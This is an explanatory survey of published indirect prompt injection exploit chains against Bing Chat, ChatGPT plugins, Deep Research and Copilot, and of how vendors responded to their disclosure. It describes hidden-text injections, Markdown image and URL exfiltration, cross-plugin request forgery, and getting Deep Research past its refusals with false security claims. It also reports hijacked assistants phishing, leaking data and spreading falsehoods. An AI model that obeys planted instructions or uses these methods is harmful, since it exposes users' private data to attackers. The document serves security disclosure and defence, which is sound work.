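# Published indirect prompt injection exploit chains against AI assistants and what followed them

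## How an indirect prompt injection chain works and how one is disclosed

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an AI assistant reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, among other systems. Since then, security researchers have published working attacks on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Gemini, Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot and many smaller products. Most of the well-known attacks steal data, and most are exploit chains, in which the attacker uses several weaknesses one after another because no single one would achieve the aim.

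The planted text needs no special format. Microsoft (2025) notes in an account of its own defences that a plain text file can carry an injection, and that attackers can hide the words from human readers by using white text on a white background.

In indirect prompt injection the user is the victim, whereas in direct prompt injection the user is the attacker and types the hostile prompt. An indirect attacker may have no account on the system, but the assistant works with the victim's permissions and can open whatever the victim can. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* rates indirect attacks as the greater risk because they can give outsiders access to privileged information. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, complains that many developers take the term to mean jailbreaking, where a user tricks a chatbot into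 saying something its maker forbids. He says they then dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and leave their own products exposed.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The application combines its own instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text into that sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers separate the parts with labels and delimiters, but these markers are also text in the sequence. They help in practice but don't create a "hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

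Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is misleading. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by marking which part is data, and the database engine never runs that part as a command. A language model has no such distinction between data and commands. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a class of flaw in which an attacker tricks a privileged program into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

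*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) gives a formal argument for that pessimism. It starts from the fact that a model turns each token into a vector, and the word "you" gets the same vector whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's email. Suppose an ideal detector looks at one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it. If both are equally likely beforehand, its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. When the sets are identical, TV is 0 and the detector can only guess at random. TV reaches 1 only when the sets do not overlap, so any overlap leaves some error that no amount of training or filtering inside the model can remove.

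How much this proves depends on where the overlap occurs. The overlap is obvious for single word vectors. For the deeper layers, where the model has combined each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and cite the success of known attacks as support. An error above zero may also be small. The result rules out a guarantee from inside the model, but it does not show how often attacks work or cover designs in which a program outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead.

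Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the confusion directly. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags that mark different speakers, such as system, user and tool output, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only to detect the tags. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. They still scored 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words, so style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.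 The method needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot directly show what happens inside closed products such as Copilot.

Attacks do not always succeed, and models have become harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (August 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that no AI agent was secure against these attacks. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026), he still held that prevention is impossible in general, but saw much better blocking in specific cases. He cited benchmark results in which attackers succeeded against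 Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with fifteen. For the best model from any other company, the rate within fifteen attempts was 16.5%. In September, Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. *FrontierBreach*, a test built on office tasks by the security company PromptArmor, still records successful attacks on models from every provider. Even a low success rate leaves some risk, because an attacker may need only to send another email to try again.

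### What a data-stealing chain needs

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI assistant: the assistant has access to private data, reads content that the attacker can influence, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, even if the model still follows planted instructions.

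Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a flaw in Microsoft's site for trying out models. The flaw gave attackers a working exfiltration channel, a route by which private data leaves the assistant and reaches the attacker. The security blog rated it only medium because the playground had no feature that could pull in outside content, so an attacker had no way to deliver an indirect prompt injection.

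### One chain, step by step

If an employee's AI assistant can search her mailbox and her company's files, an attacker can send her an email that looks routine but contains planted instructions for the assistant. The attack can work even if she never opens the email.

Some days later she asks the assistant to summarise recent messages about a project. Assistants of this sort use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches documents or messages for passages that match the request and adds them to the model's input. The attacker has written the email to match likely questions, so the search returns it along with the genuine messages. An injection classifier, a filter that tries to recognise planted instructions before the model reads them, should stop the chain here. Researchers call the one in Microsoft's Copilot the XPIA classifier, after Microsoft's acronym for the attack. Such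 filters are trained on known attacks, so an attacker may get past them by rephrasing the instruction.

If the email gets past the filter, the model reads it and follows the instructions in it. The model finds something private, perhaps a password in another message. Access controls do not help much because the employee is allowed to read that message and the assistant acts with her permissions. Tighter limits on what the assistant can search would reduce what the attacker could steal.

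The attacker then has to get the data out, and one method is a Markdown image leak. Chat interfaces commonly display answers written in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, in which a picture is written as a web address. The assistant writes an image link that points to the attacker's server and includes the private data in the address. A link filter should catch this by removing addresses the vendor has not approved before the answer is displayed. The browser then enforces a content security policy (CSP), a list of the domains from which the page may load images and other resources. If the link gets past the filter and its domain is on the list, the browser requests the image, and that request delivers the private data to the attacker even if no image comes back.

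The employee only asked for a summary, so this is a zero-click attack. If the assistant had produced a link that she needed to click, it would be a one-click attack.

When an assistant can send messages or call other tools, a vendor can require the user's approval before it does. Copilot in Outlook, for example, drafts an email but leaves the user to send it. This safeguard does not stop data from leaving through an image request, because browsers load images automatically.

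A small flaw can defeat any of these safeguards. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses the exploit chain of the same name, in which researchers got past Microsoft 365 Copilot's classifier, link filter and CSP in turn. The weak spot is often the CSP's allow-list, and Willison's running collection of cases, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, includes several examples. Salesforce's list still contained an expired domain, which researchers bought and used to receive the data. The email product Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so anyone could set up a form there to collect the data. Both companies have since fixed these flaws.

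Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. A rule that blocks all outside images is deterministic, provided it has no gaps. This distinction helps explain why vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases in Willison's list, usually by closing the exfiltration channel. The model can still follow planted instructions after such a fix, so the chain works again if someone finds another way to send data out.

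### From private report to publication

Researchers who find a chain usually report it privately to the vendor and publish after a fix or an agreed date, a practice called coordinated disclosure. To triage the report, the vendor reproduces the attack, decides whether it counts as a security flaw and judges how serious it is. Microsoft treats a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend.

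Vendors can reach opposite decisions about the same weakness. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft fixed the Markdown image leak in Bing Chat and Anthropic fixed it in Claude, while OpenAI at the time classed it as "won't fix", meaning that it accepted the report but chose to change nothing. In Willison's collection, the maker of the coding tool Cursor called one reported attack a known issue, and Google marked a report about one of its own coding tools as intended behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic told a researcher that it had already found the flaw he had reported internally. It fixed the flaw but paid no reward.

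Fixes for cloud assistants are normally server-side, meaning the vendor repairs its own servers and customers have nothing to install. A flaw may also receive a CVE, which is a public identifier, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. Administrators of installed software use these entries to find out what to patch, but when the fix is server-side, the entries may be the only way a customer learns that the flaw existed.

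### Fixes, warnings and attacks

Publishing an exploit chain could produce fixes, warn the organisations that use the product, or give attackers a method. The order of events does not settle whether publication had any of these effects. Aim Labs, the security firm that found EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) records that the repair was already in place when the details came out in June. Publication cannot have caused that repair, though the prospect of it may have made Microsoft act faster.

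Good evidence that publication led to a fix would be a vendor's statement that it acted because of a published attack, or a vendor that refused a private report and reversed itself once the details were public. Microsoft credits a report by the researcher Johann Rehberger for its decision to block image leaks, which is evidence that private reporting works but little evidence about the effect of publication. Publication might also lead to repairs at companies that never received a report. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that Google collects publicly disclosed attacks and reproduces them to check its own products. Showing that this led to a repair in a given case would require tracing a change at Google to a particular disclosure.

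Publication works as a warning if it reaches deployers, the organisations that turn on an assistant for their own staff or customers. A vendor's notice to its customers would be evidence of that, as would official guidance that cites the case. The evidence would be stronger if a deployer were on record as having restricted or switched off a feature because of the case. Press coverage shows only that a warning was available.

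A published method counts as used in the wild only if someone other than a researcher used it against people who did not consent. A researcher's demonstration on a live product does not count, however realistic. Titles can mislead on this point. *EchoLeak* (2025) has "real-world" in its subtitle because the researchers attacked a product already in use. Evidence of use in the wild would be an incident report, server logs, an identified victim, or planted instructions found on a live site and aimed at real users. Linking such an attack to a publication requires further evidence, such as wording or a technical quirk copied from the published version, because attackers can discover the same weakness themselves. A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none took place, because victims of a zero-click leak may notice nothing and the vendor often holds the logs that would reveal it.

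## Bing Chat, 2023: web pages that gave the chatbot orders

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, Bing Chat. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web. It also appeared in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the user's open page with their permission. Web pages contain a lot of text that their owners did not write, such as comments and advertisements, and all of it could now end up in the model's input.

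### From a preprint to a live product

The researchers who named indirect prompt injection did so before trying it on Bing Chat. Koltermann (2023) describes the research in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation*, written for CISPA, the German research centre where several of them worked. In mid-February, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres, of the security company sequire technology, came to CISPA with the hypothesis that applications built around language models were vulnerable to this kind of attack. The group ran its first experiments and wrote them up within a week.

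For that first version, Greshake and colleagues mostly tested applications they had built around text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They acknowledged that they could not check whether products on the market had the same weakness. They also tested one commercial coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, and found that text planted in a software package could change the code it suggested, though the effect was much weaker in larger projects.

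The group got access to Bing Chat only after releasing the preprint, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, and the techniques worked there too. Greshake put a demonstration online, and Willison (2023) linked to it on 1 March. The page contained instructions in text with a font size of zero, so a visitor saw nothing unusual. When the visitor started any conversation in the sidebar, even one that wasn't about the page, Bing Chat took on the persona described in the hidden text, including a pirate accent, and tried to find out the visitor's name. In another example, it claimed to be placing an order and asked for credit card details.

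Greshake told Vice that the planted text stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. He added that an attacker could plant the text in a comment, without needing to control the whole site.

### What ran on Bing Chat and what ran elsewhere

A longer version of the paper, released in May, added a broad set of tests on the live Bing Chat. The researchers saved web pages as local files, opened them in Edge and let the sidebar read them. They avoided public pages because other people's chatbots might have read the instructions.

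In the data theft test, Bing Chat coaxed the user into giving a real name, then put the name in the address of a link it offered as further reading. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. Other hidden instructions made the chatbot carry out phishing by promising a gift voucher to users who logged in through the attacker's link.

Some tests distorted the answers instead. One page told Bing Chat to use nothing from the *New York Times*. In one session the chatbot searched for support for this, and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge as evidence of lost credibility. Another page got the chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Greshake and colleagues also made Bing Chat time out or return links without text. When they made it garble its own search terms, it sometimes invented an answer and cited an irrelevant page.

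Microsoft's safeguard, a filter, failed. It seemed to check what users typed and what the chatbot wrote back, but not what the chatbot read from web pages.

The researchers did not measure success rates, so the reliability of these attacks is unclear. They found that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks required. Some evidence also suggests that the attack did not depend on local files. In April, MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) described a successful injection against Bing by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who had added a message in white text to his online biography.

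Greshake and colleagues did not run the paper's more dramatic attacks on Bing Chat. They built a mock email assistant and gave it a message with instructions to forward that message to everyone in the address book, and the assistant did so. In other mock applications, a planted instruction stayed in the assistant's long-term memory and took effect again in a new session, or gave the attacker remote control by making the assistant fetch new instructions from the attacker's server before each answer. These set-ups favoured the attacker. In the email and remote-control tests on GPT-4, the researchers passed the hostile text to the model as a system message, which normally holds the developer's own instructions. The results would apply directly only to a real product with the same flaw. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, which were closer to the assistants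 they had in mind.

The researchers predicted from these results that injections would be used to steal data, commit fraud and spread malware, and that some would copy themselves from one assistant to another. They also expected attackers to use search chatbots for disinformation, defamation and advertising that users would not recognise as such. They worried that people check an answer less carefully when it comes with citations and a search engine's name on it.

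The predictions that attacks could persist and spread themselves have held up fairly well. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that attacks on working products had grown from three stages to five in about three years. They count persistence and spread between systems among the stages. But their review combines researchers' demonstrations with real incidents, so it cannot show how often criminals used these techniques.

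### An image link that carried out the conversation

Greshake's method of stealing a user's name worked only if the user revealed it and clicked a link. *Bing Chat*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a chain that required neither step.

The victim opens a web page on which an attacker has placed text, for example in a comment or an advertisement, and starts a conversation with Bing Chat. The chatbot reads the page, including the attacker's text, and follows the instructions in it. In Rehberger's demonstration, the planted text took over Bing Chat at once, but the theft began a couple of conversation turns later, a delay he had built in to show how much control the text had. Bing Chat then wrote a Markdown image link to his server, with a short encoded summary of the page and the conversation in the address. Rehberger had also instructed it to include any passwords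 or secrets on the page, and the data that reached his server included a test secret he had placed further down the page.

The attack leaked data through a Markdown image. Bing Chat's interface converted the model's Markdown into an ordinary HTML image, and the browser automatically requested that image from whatever address the model had written. The user only had to open a page and chat beside it, which was normal use of the product, so the attack was zero-click.

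The chain gave a commenter access to what the same page showed another logged-in user, which a commenter normally cannot see. Bing Chat could see that private material, and it treated the material and the comment as one text.

One weakness was in the model, which readily followed instructions in a web page's text, as Greshake had already made public. The other was in the interface, which loaded images from any server the model named, a problem web developers know how to fix.

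### The repair

Rehberger reported the chain to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told him on 15 June, 68 days after the report, that a fix was in place. He published after that, as is usual in coordinated disclosure, and his post included the full text of the attack. Brodt and colleagues date the post to June 2023.

When Rehberger tried his old attacks again, they failed. He noticed that Microsoft had introduced a content security policy that allowed images from only four domains, all of them Bing's own.

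Rehberger's account of the fix is based on these tests. He writes that he does not know the full details and that Microsoft may have taken other steps. He also suspected that his test domain was on some kind of blocklist in Bing Chat. If so, the failure of his old attacks proves little by itself, since an attacker with a different domain might still have succeeded. The policy is better evidence because it applies to every domain not on its allowlist, and anyone can inspect it in a browser.

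Nothing in the account indicates that Microsoft made the model less willing to obey a web page. The policy he describes concerns images, so it would not stop a user from clicking a link with private data in its address, the route Greshake and colleagues had used in the spring. Researchers later got around such a policy in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison (2025) describes as an extended variant of the same pattern.

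The method of leaking data through images was public while Microsoft worked on the fix. On 14 April, six days after Rehberger's report, Willison (2023) linked to Roman Samoilenko's account of the same leak in ChatGPT. For the next two months, anyone who read it could have tried the method on Bing Chat. Rehberger mentions no sign that anyone did, though he would have had no way of knowing.

### What each publication achieved

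In response to Greshake's work, Microsoft told Vice that it was taking "appropriate action" and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. It also stopped Bing Chat from reading sites on GitHub Pages, the free hosting service where Greshake had put his demonstration. Because Microsoft singled out that host, the demonstration very likely prompted the block. The block was a poor fix because an attacker could put the same text on any other site. Greshake and his co-authors had also told Microsoft privately once they saw that the attacks worked on Bing, so that report may have contributed to the block too.

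It is unclear what would have fixed the problem. Greshake and colleagues considered several defenses and found a problem with each. Vendors could train a model to refuse bad requests, but new jailbreaks had kept appearing as they fixed old ones. A second model could filter instructions out of web pages before the main model read them, but a model capable enough to understand disguised instructions might also follow them, and a simpler one might miss them. A supervisor that never reads the page could catch some scams but would struggle with disinformation, since it would have nothing to compare the answer with.

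OpenAI was more hopeful. The day before the Vice article, it published a message format that labels the source of each piece of text, and its developers wrote that this could help to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". Labels alone did not solve them. Experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell three years later suggest why, as the style of a passage influenced models more than its label did.

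By August 2023 the researchers had taken a firmer view. In *Compromising LLMs*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) said that "there can be no mitigation". That is too strong if it covers the consequences of an injection, because two months earlier Microsoft had closed the Bing Chat image route shown in the same slides. The claim holds up better if it refers to the underlying weakness, since Brodt and colleagues still describe models as unable to reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

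The paper had more effect as a warning. Koltermann says the February version helped lead to a position paper on large language models from the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. In July the agency published a warning specifically about the flaw, BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), and called it an "intrinsic vulnerability" in the title. The agency advised companies to assess the risk before connecting a language model to other systems, and to have a person approve any action that could do serious damage. Endres, in *Gezieltes Kompromittiern von Sprachmodellen*, says the July warning was based on the group's research. He says the same of the decision by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, to put prompt injection first in its list for language models.

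Some of this credit comes from people with a stake in it. Koltermann was writing for the researchers' own institution, Endres is one of the researchers, and Greshake helped write the OWASP list. OWASP's entry also covers direct prompt injection, which was known before their paper. The link to the BSI is more convincing because the agency's warning uses the name the researchers had coined five months earlier. But they had also contacted the BSI directly, so the agency may not have needed the paper to learn of the problem.

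The researchers also released all their Bing prompts and the code of their mock applications, arguing that users needed to know about the risk while companies were adding language models to so many products. Withholding the prompts would probably not have delayed attackers for long, because the first drafts worked so easily.

Rehberger's private report led Microsoft to fix the leak in Bing Chat before he published his post. He hoped the post would put pressure on OpenAI, which had answered his report of the same leak in ChatGPT with "won't fix", as he notes in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

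The post described a specific fault and a repair that other developers could copy. But on 24 July, less than six weeks after the Bing fix, Rehberger reported the same leak in another Microsoft product, Azure AI Playground. Microsoft finished that repair on 13 September. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft appeared to use a different technique this time, inserting a space into the Markdown so that the interface no longer recognised it as an image. By December 2024, Rehberger had found and reported the image leak in eleven products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Discord, according to *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024).

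## ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025: plugins, image links and Deep Research

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. The plugins, most of them from other companies, let ChatGPT read web pages, search for flights or work in a user's accounts. Before that, planted text generally reached ChatGPT only if a user pasted it into the chat. With plugins, ChatGPT could fetch the text itself and open private data that an attacker might want to steal.

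### How a web page could reach the user's email

In May 2023, Johann Rehberger reported that text on a web page could make ChatGPT call a plugin the user had not asked for. In a test he describes in *ChatGPT Plugins*, ChatGPT read a page, followed the instructions on it and searched for flights with Expedia's plugin. A flight search does little harm, so he looked for a plugin with access to private data and chose the one from Zapier, an automation service, which could read a user's email, files and Slack messages.

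Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes a zero-click exploit chain. The victim has enabled Zapier and WebPilot, a plugin that fetches web pages, and asks ChatGPT to read a page on which an attacker has planted instructions. ChatGPT follows them and uses Zapier to get the latest email. It summarises the email, adds the summary to a web address on the attacker's server and has WebPilot open that address, which sends the summary to the attacker.

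The flaw was in ChatGPT, which let text returned by one plugin trigger a call to another without the user's approval. The plugins, WebPilot and Zapier, both worked as designed. ChatGPT sometimes asked for confirmation, but Rehberger planted text instructing it not to. A confirmation step gives little protection if injected instructions can make the model skip it.

Rehberger called the technique cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an older attack on web browsers. In that attack, when the victim opens a hostile page, code on it makes the browser send a request to another system, such as a command to the victim's home router to change its firewall settings. The receiving system accepts the request because it comes from the victim's browser, often with the victim's login attached. In the newer attack, ChatGPT takes the place of the browser. Zapier received a request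 from ChatGPT on behalf of a user who had authorised it, and had no way to detect that a stranger had written the instruction.

The plugin attack is worse in one respect, because ChatGPT reads the plugin's reply and can pass it on. Browsers normally stop a hostile page from reading another site's reply, so the older attack is mainly useful for changing things. With ChatGPT, even a plugin that only looks things up can leak data, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out.

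At first, Rehberger published a screenshot of the result and withheld the prompt. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, linked to the screenshot on 19 May and called the attack the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that he had seen. He added that the screenshot gave a good idea of what had happened, because ChatGPT had listed the steps it was about to take. So withholding the prompt can't have hidden much from a capable attacker.

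Rehberger later released the prompt in the post that reported Zapier's fix. Zapier had promptly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. A confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because planted instructions could have made ChatGPT open it. The fix protected Zapier's users but did not change ChatGPT, so developers of other plugins still had to solve the problem themselves. Rehberger describes the flaw as found "in the wild", meaning in a working product, and mentions no victim who had not consented.

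### The store rule and "Chat with Code"

OpenAI then told developers that its plugin store would reject plugins that took actions without asking the user to confirm. Rehberger felt "slightly responsible" for the rule and checked whether OpenAI enforced it. According to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he downloaded the descriptions of all 445 plugins in the store and looked for those that used OAuth, which lets one service act in a user's account on another, because they probably had access to personal data or could act in the user's name. He found 51. He tested only a few plugins and found several that a web page could hijack, so the number of vulnerable plugins among the 51 is unknown.

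One vulnerable plugin, Chat with Code, let ChatGPT work with a user's projects on GitHub, a site where developers store code. In Rehberger's demonstration, instructions on a web page made ChatGPT switch all of the user's private projects to public, and the plugin did not ask the user to confirm.

Later, a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted something on GitHub by itself, apparently by accident, while the Chat with Code plugin was switched on. The topic reached the front page of Hacker News. A few hours later, OpenAI removed the plugin from the store for breaking the confirmation rule.

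The timing suggests that public attention prompted the removal. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times in the preceding months, with little response. But a user's odd experience may have drawn as much of that attention as the published exploit did. The removal affected only one plugin, and Rehberger warned that others remained vulnerable.

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined 268 plugins that were in the store on 6 June 2023. They judged OpenAI's restrictions a step in the right direction but insufficient, and its review process weak. This supports Rehberger's view, but not independently, because their evidence on enforcement came partly from his posts and partly from some developers' experience.

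Iqbal and colleagues describe the rule as requiring confirmation for requests that might alter a user's data. Fetching an email doesn't alter any data, so a plugin could have followed the rule and still supplied the data for an attack like the one on Zapier. OpenAI later replaced plugins with Actions, which work in a similar way inside GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build.

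### The image leak that OpenAI declined to fix

The Zapier chain used a plugin to send the data out. Attackers could also extract data from ChatGPT without a plugin, through the same Markdown image leak that Microsoft closed in Bing Chat. Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later.

Samoilenko published *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* in April. In his version, the victim copies text from a hostile website, and code on the site secretly adds instructions to the copied text. Once the victim pastes it into ChatGPT, the chatbot adds an invisible one-pixel image to its answers, and each image request can carry the user's latest message to the attacker. Samoilenko reported that his prompts sometimes failed. ChatGPT would readily send out a user's earlier message or code, but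 he found it very difficult to extract passwords or access keys. He thought users should check what they paste, and he advised OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from putting Markdown images in its answers.

Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI on 9 April, by email because the company had no bug bounty programme in early 2023. He pointed out that plugins would let attackers exploit it remotely. OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* gives the formal result as "won't fix".

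Samoilenko's version required the victim to paste in the attacker's text, which makes the ruling easier to understand. By May, Rehberger had shown that ChatGPT could instead pick up the instructions from a web page through WebPilot and then leak the earlier conversation, including a test secret he had typed into it.

Long conversations are hard to fit in an image address, so in September Rehberger had ChatGPT use another plugin to turn the conversation into an online document. The image request then needed to carry only the link to that document. The same method worked with plugins that made diagrams and videos. On 23 September he sent OpenAI a draft of his post and received an automated reply.

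In November Rehberger built a GPT that asked people for personal information and sent it out through hidden images. The attacker was the GPT's creator, so no web page had to take over the assistant, but the data left by the same route. Rehberger reported the GPT on 13 November. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up questions, according to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*. He then published a demonstration, which the trade publication SecurityWeek covered.

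### The partial fix of December 2023

In December, Rehberger demonstrated the data-stealing GPT live on a volunteer, whose conversation arrived on Rehberger's server. The next morning he found that OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT handled images.

ChatGPT's web app now sent each image address to OpenAI's servers before loading the image. If the servers flagged the address as unsafe, the app did not load the image, so the attacker received no request. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* calls this a step in the right direction but describes several weaknesses.

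The check still let some images through from servers OpenAI had no evident reason to trust. When Rehberger tried 36 nearly identical addresses on his own site, nine passed, and he could not see why those nine were safer than the rest. An attacker could use this to leak data a few characters at a time, though the user might notice. He suggested that OpenAI limit the number of images in each answer.

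Outsiders also could not see the check's criteria, because OpenAI kept them on its own servers instead of using a content security policy. Each app had to call the check itself, so apps without that code had no protection. The iPhone app still leaked data as before, and Rehberger assumed that the Android app did too.

Willison (2023) called the measure a "half-baked solution" in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. He found it odd that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside domains, and he expected a creative attacker to get past the check.

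OpenAI refused a private report, then partly reversed itself after more than eight months of public demonstrations. That order of events suggests that publication had an effect, but the evidence is incomplete, because Rehberger discovered the change through his own tests and was not certain that OpenAI intended it as a fix. During the same months OpenAI added browsing, plugins and GPTs, which made the leak more dangerous and gave the company its own reasons to act. The live demonstration probably did not affect the timing, since one night is very little time to build and release such a check.

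Rehberger and Willison had doubted the check, and at Black Hat Europe in 2024 Rehberger presented ways around it after working out parts of its logic. By 2025 an attacker could also steal more with a single injection, because ChatGPT had begun adding details from users' past conversations to the model's input. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains how an attacker could use a hostile document to steal information from unrelated chats. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, more than two years after Rehberger's first report, and this stopped the attacks he had shown.

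### ShadowLeak: a leak from OpenAI's own servers

The image check covered pictures that a user's app was about to load, but in June 2025 the security company Radware reported a chain in which the app loaded nothing. The chain targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode launched in February 2025 that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and let it search the web at the same time.

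In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the attacker sends the victim an email that looks like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. The email also contains instructions for Deep Research, which the attacker can hide from the victim. Later, the victim asks Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. Deep Research reads the attacker's email and a genuine one from HR, takes an employee's name and home address from the genuine one, puts both in a URL on the attacker's server, and opens it.

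Deep Research sent the request from OpenAI's computers, so the stolen data never passed through the employee devices or web traffic that many companies monitor. The victim saw nothing either, because the agent did not have to display an image or a link. Radware found no limit on which addresses the agent could open comparable to the one on images. ShadowLeak, like the WebPilot chain of 2023, sent the data out through a tool for reading web pages.

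The researchers' early attempts failed. Deep Research refused direct requests to send out personal data, as well as several disguised ones. When they gave it a suspicious address, it searched for the address online instead of opening it. ChatGPT showed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers find out where each attempt had failed. They got further with an email that presented the attacker's server as an official company system and told the agent to keep trying.

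Even then, the agent would not put plain personal details into a web address. The researchers finally got it to encode the details first by falsely claiming that this was a security measure. The software that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string of characters.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints part of an email that matches Radware's and says that it worked 50% of the time with the same user request. The two results may not conflict, because Radware had several working versions of the email and OpenAI does not say which version of the agent it tested. At either rate, an attacker who sent a few emails could expect to succeed against a user who made a suitable request.

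Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail. It argues that the attack would work through any connected source of text, including shared files, calendar invitations and chat messages. That is plausible because the agent reads all of them in much the same way, but Radware sells protection for AI agents and benefits if the threat is seen as broad.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for companies, and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. The fix took about seven weeks, whereas OpenAI left the image leak open for most of 2023.

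### ZombieAgent and OpenAI's new rule for web addresses

After the earlier attacks, OpenAI required ChatGPT to open web addresses exactly as it received them, without adding anything such as a name or a password. On 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around this rule. *ZombieAgent* explains that an attacker could supply a set of complete addresses, and ChatGPT would convey the data by which ones it opened, without altering any of them.

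The researchers also made the attack persist. ChatGPT has a memory feature that keeps facts about the user between conversations. To prevent attackers from misusing it, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still use memory first and the connected service afterwards. If the victim shared a hostile file with ChatGPT, instructions from the file could enter its memory, and from then on ChatGPT leaked data before it answered each message. In another test, the attack collected email addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same hostile email to those addresses.

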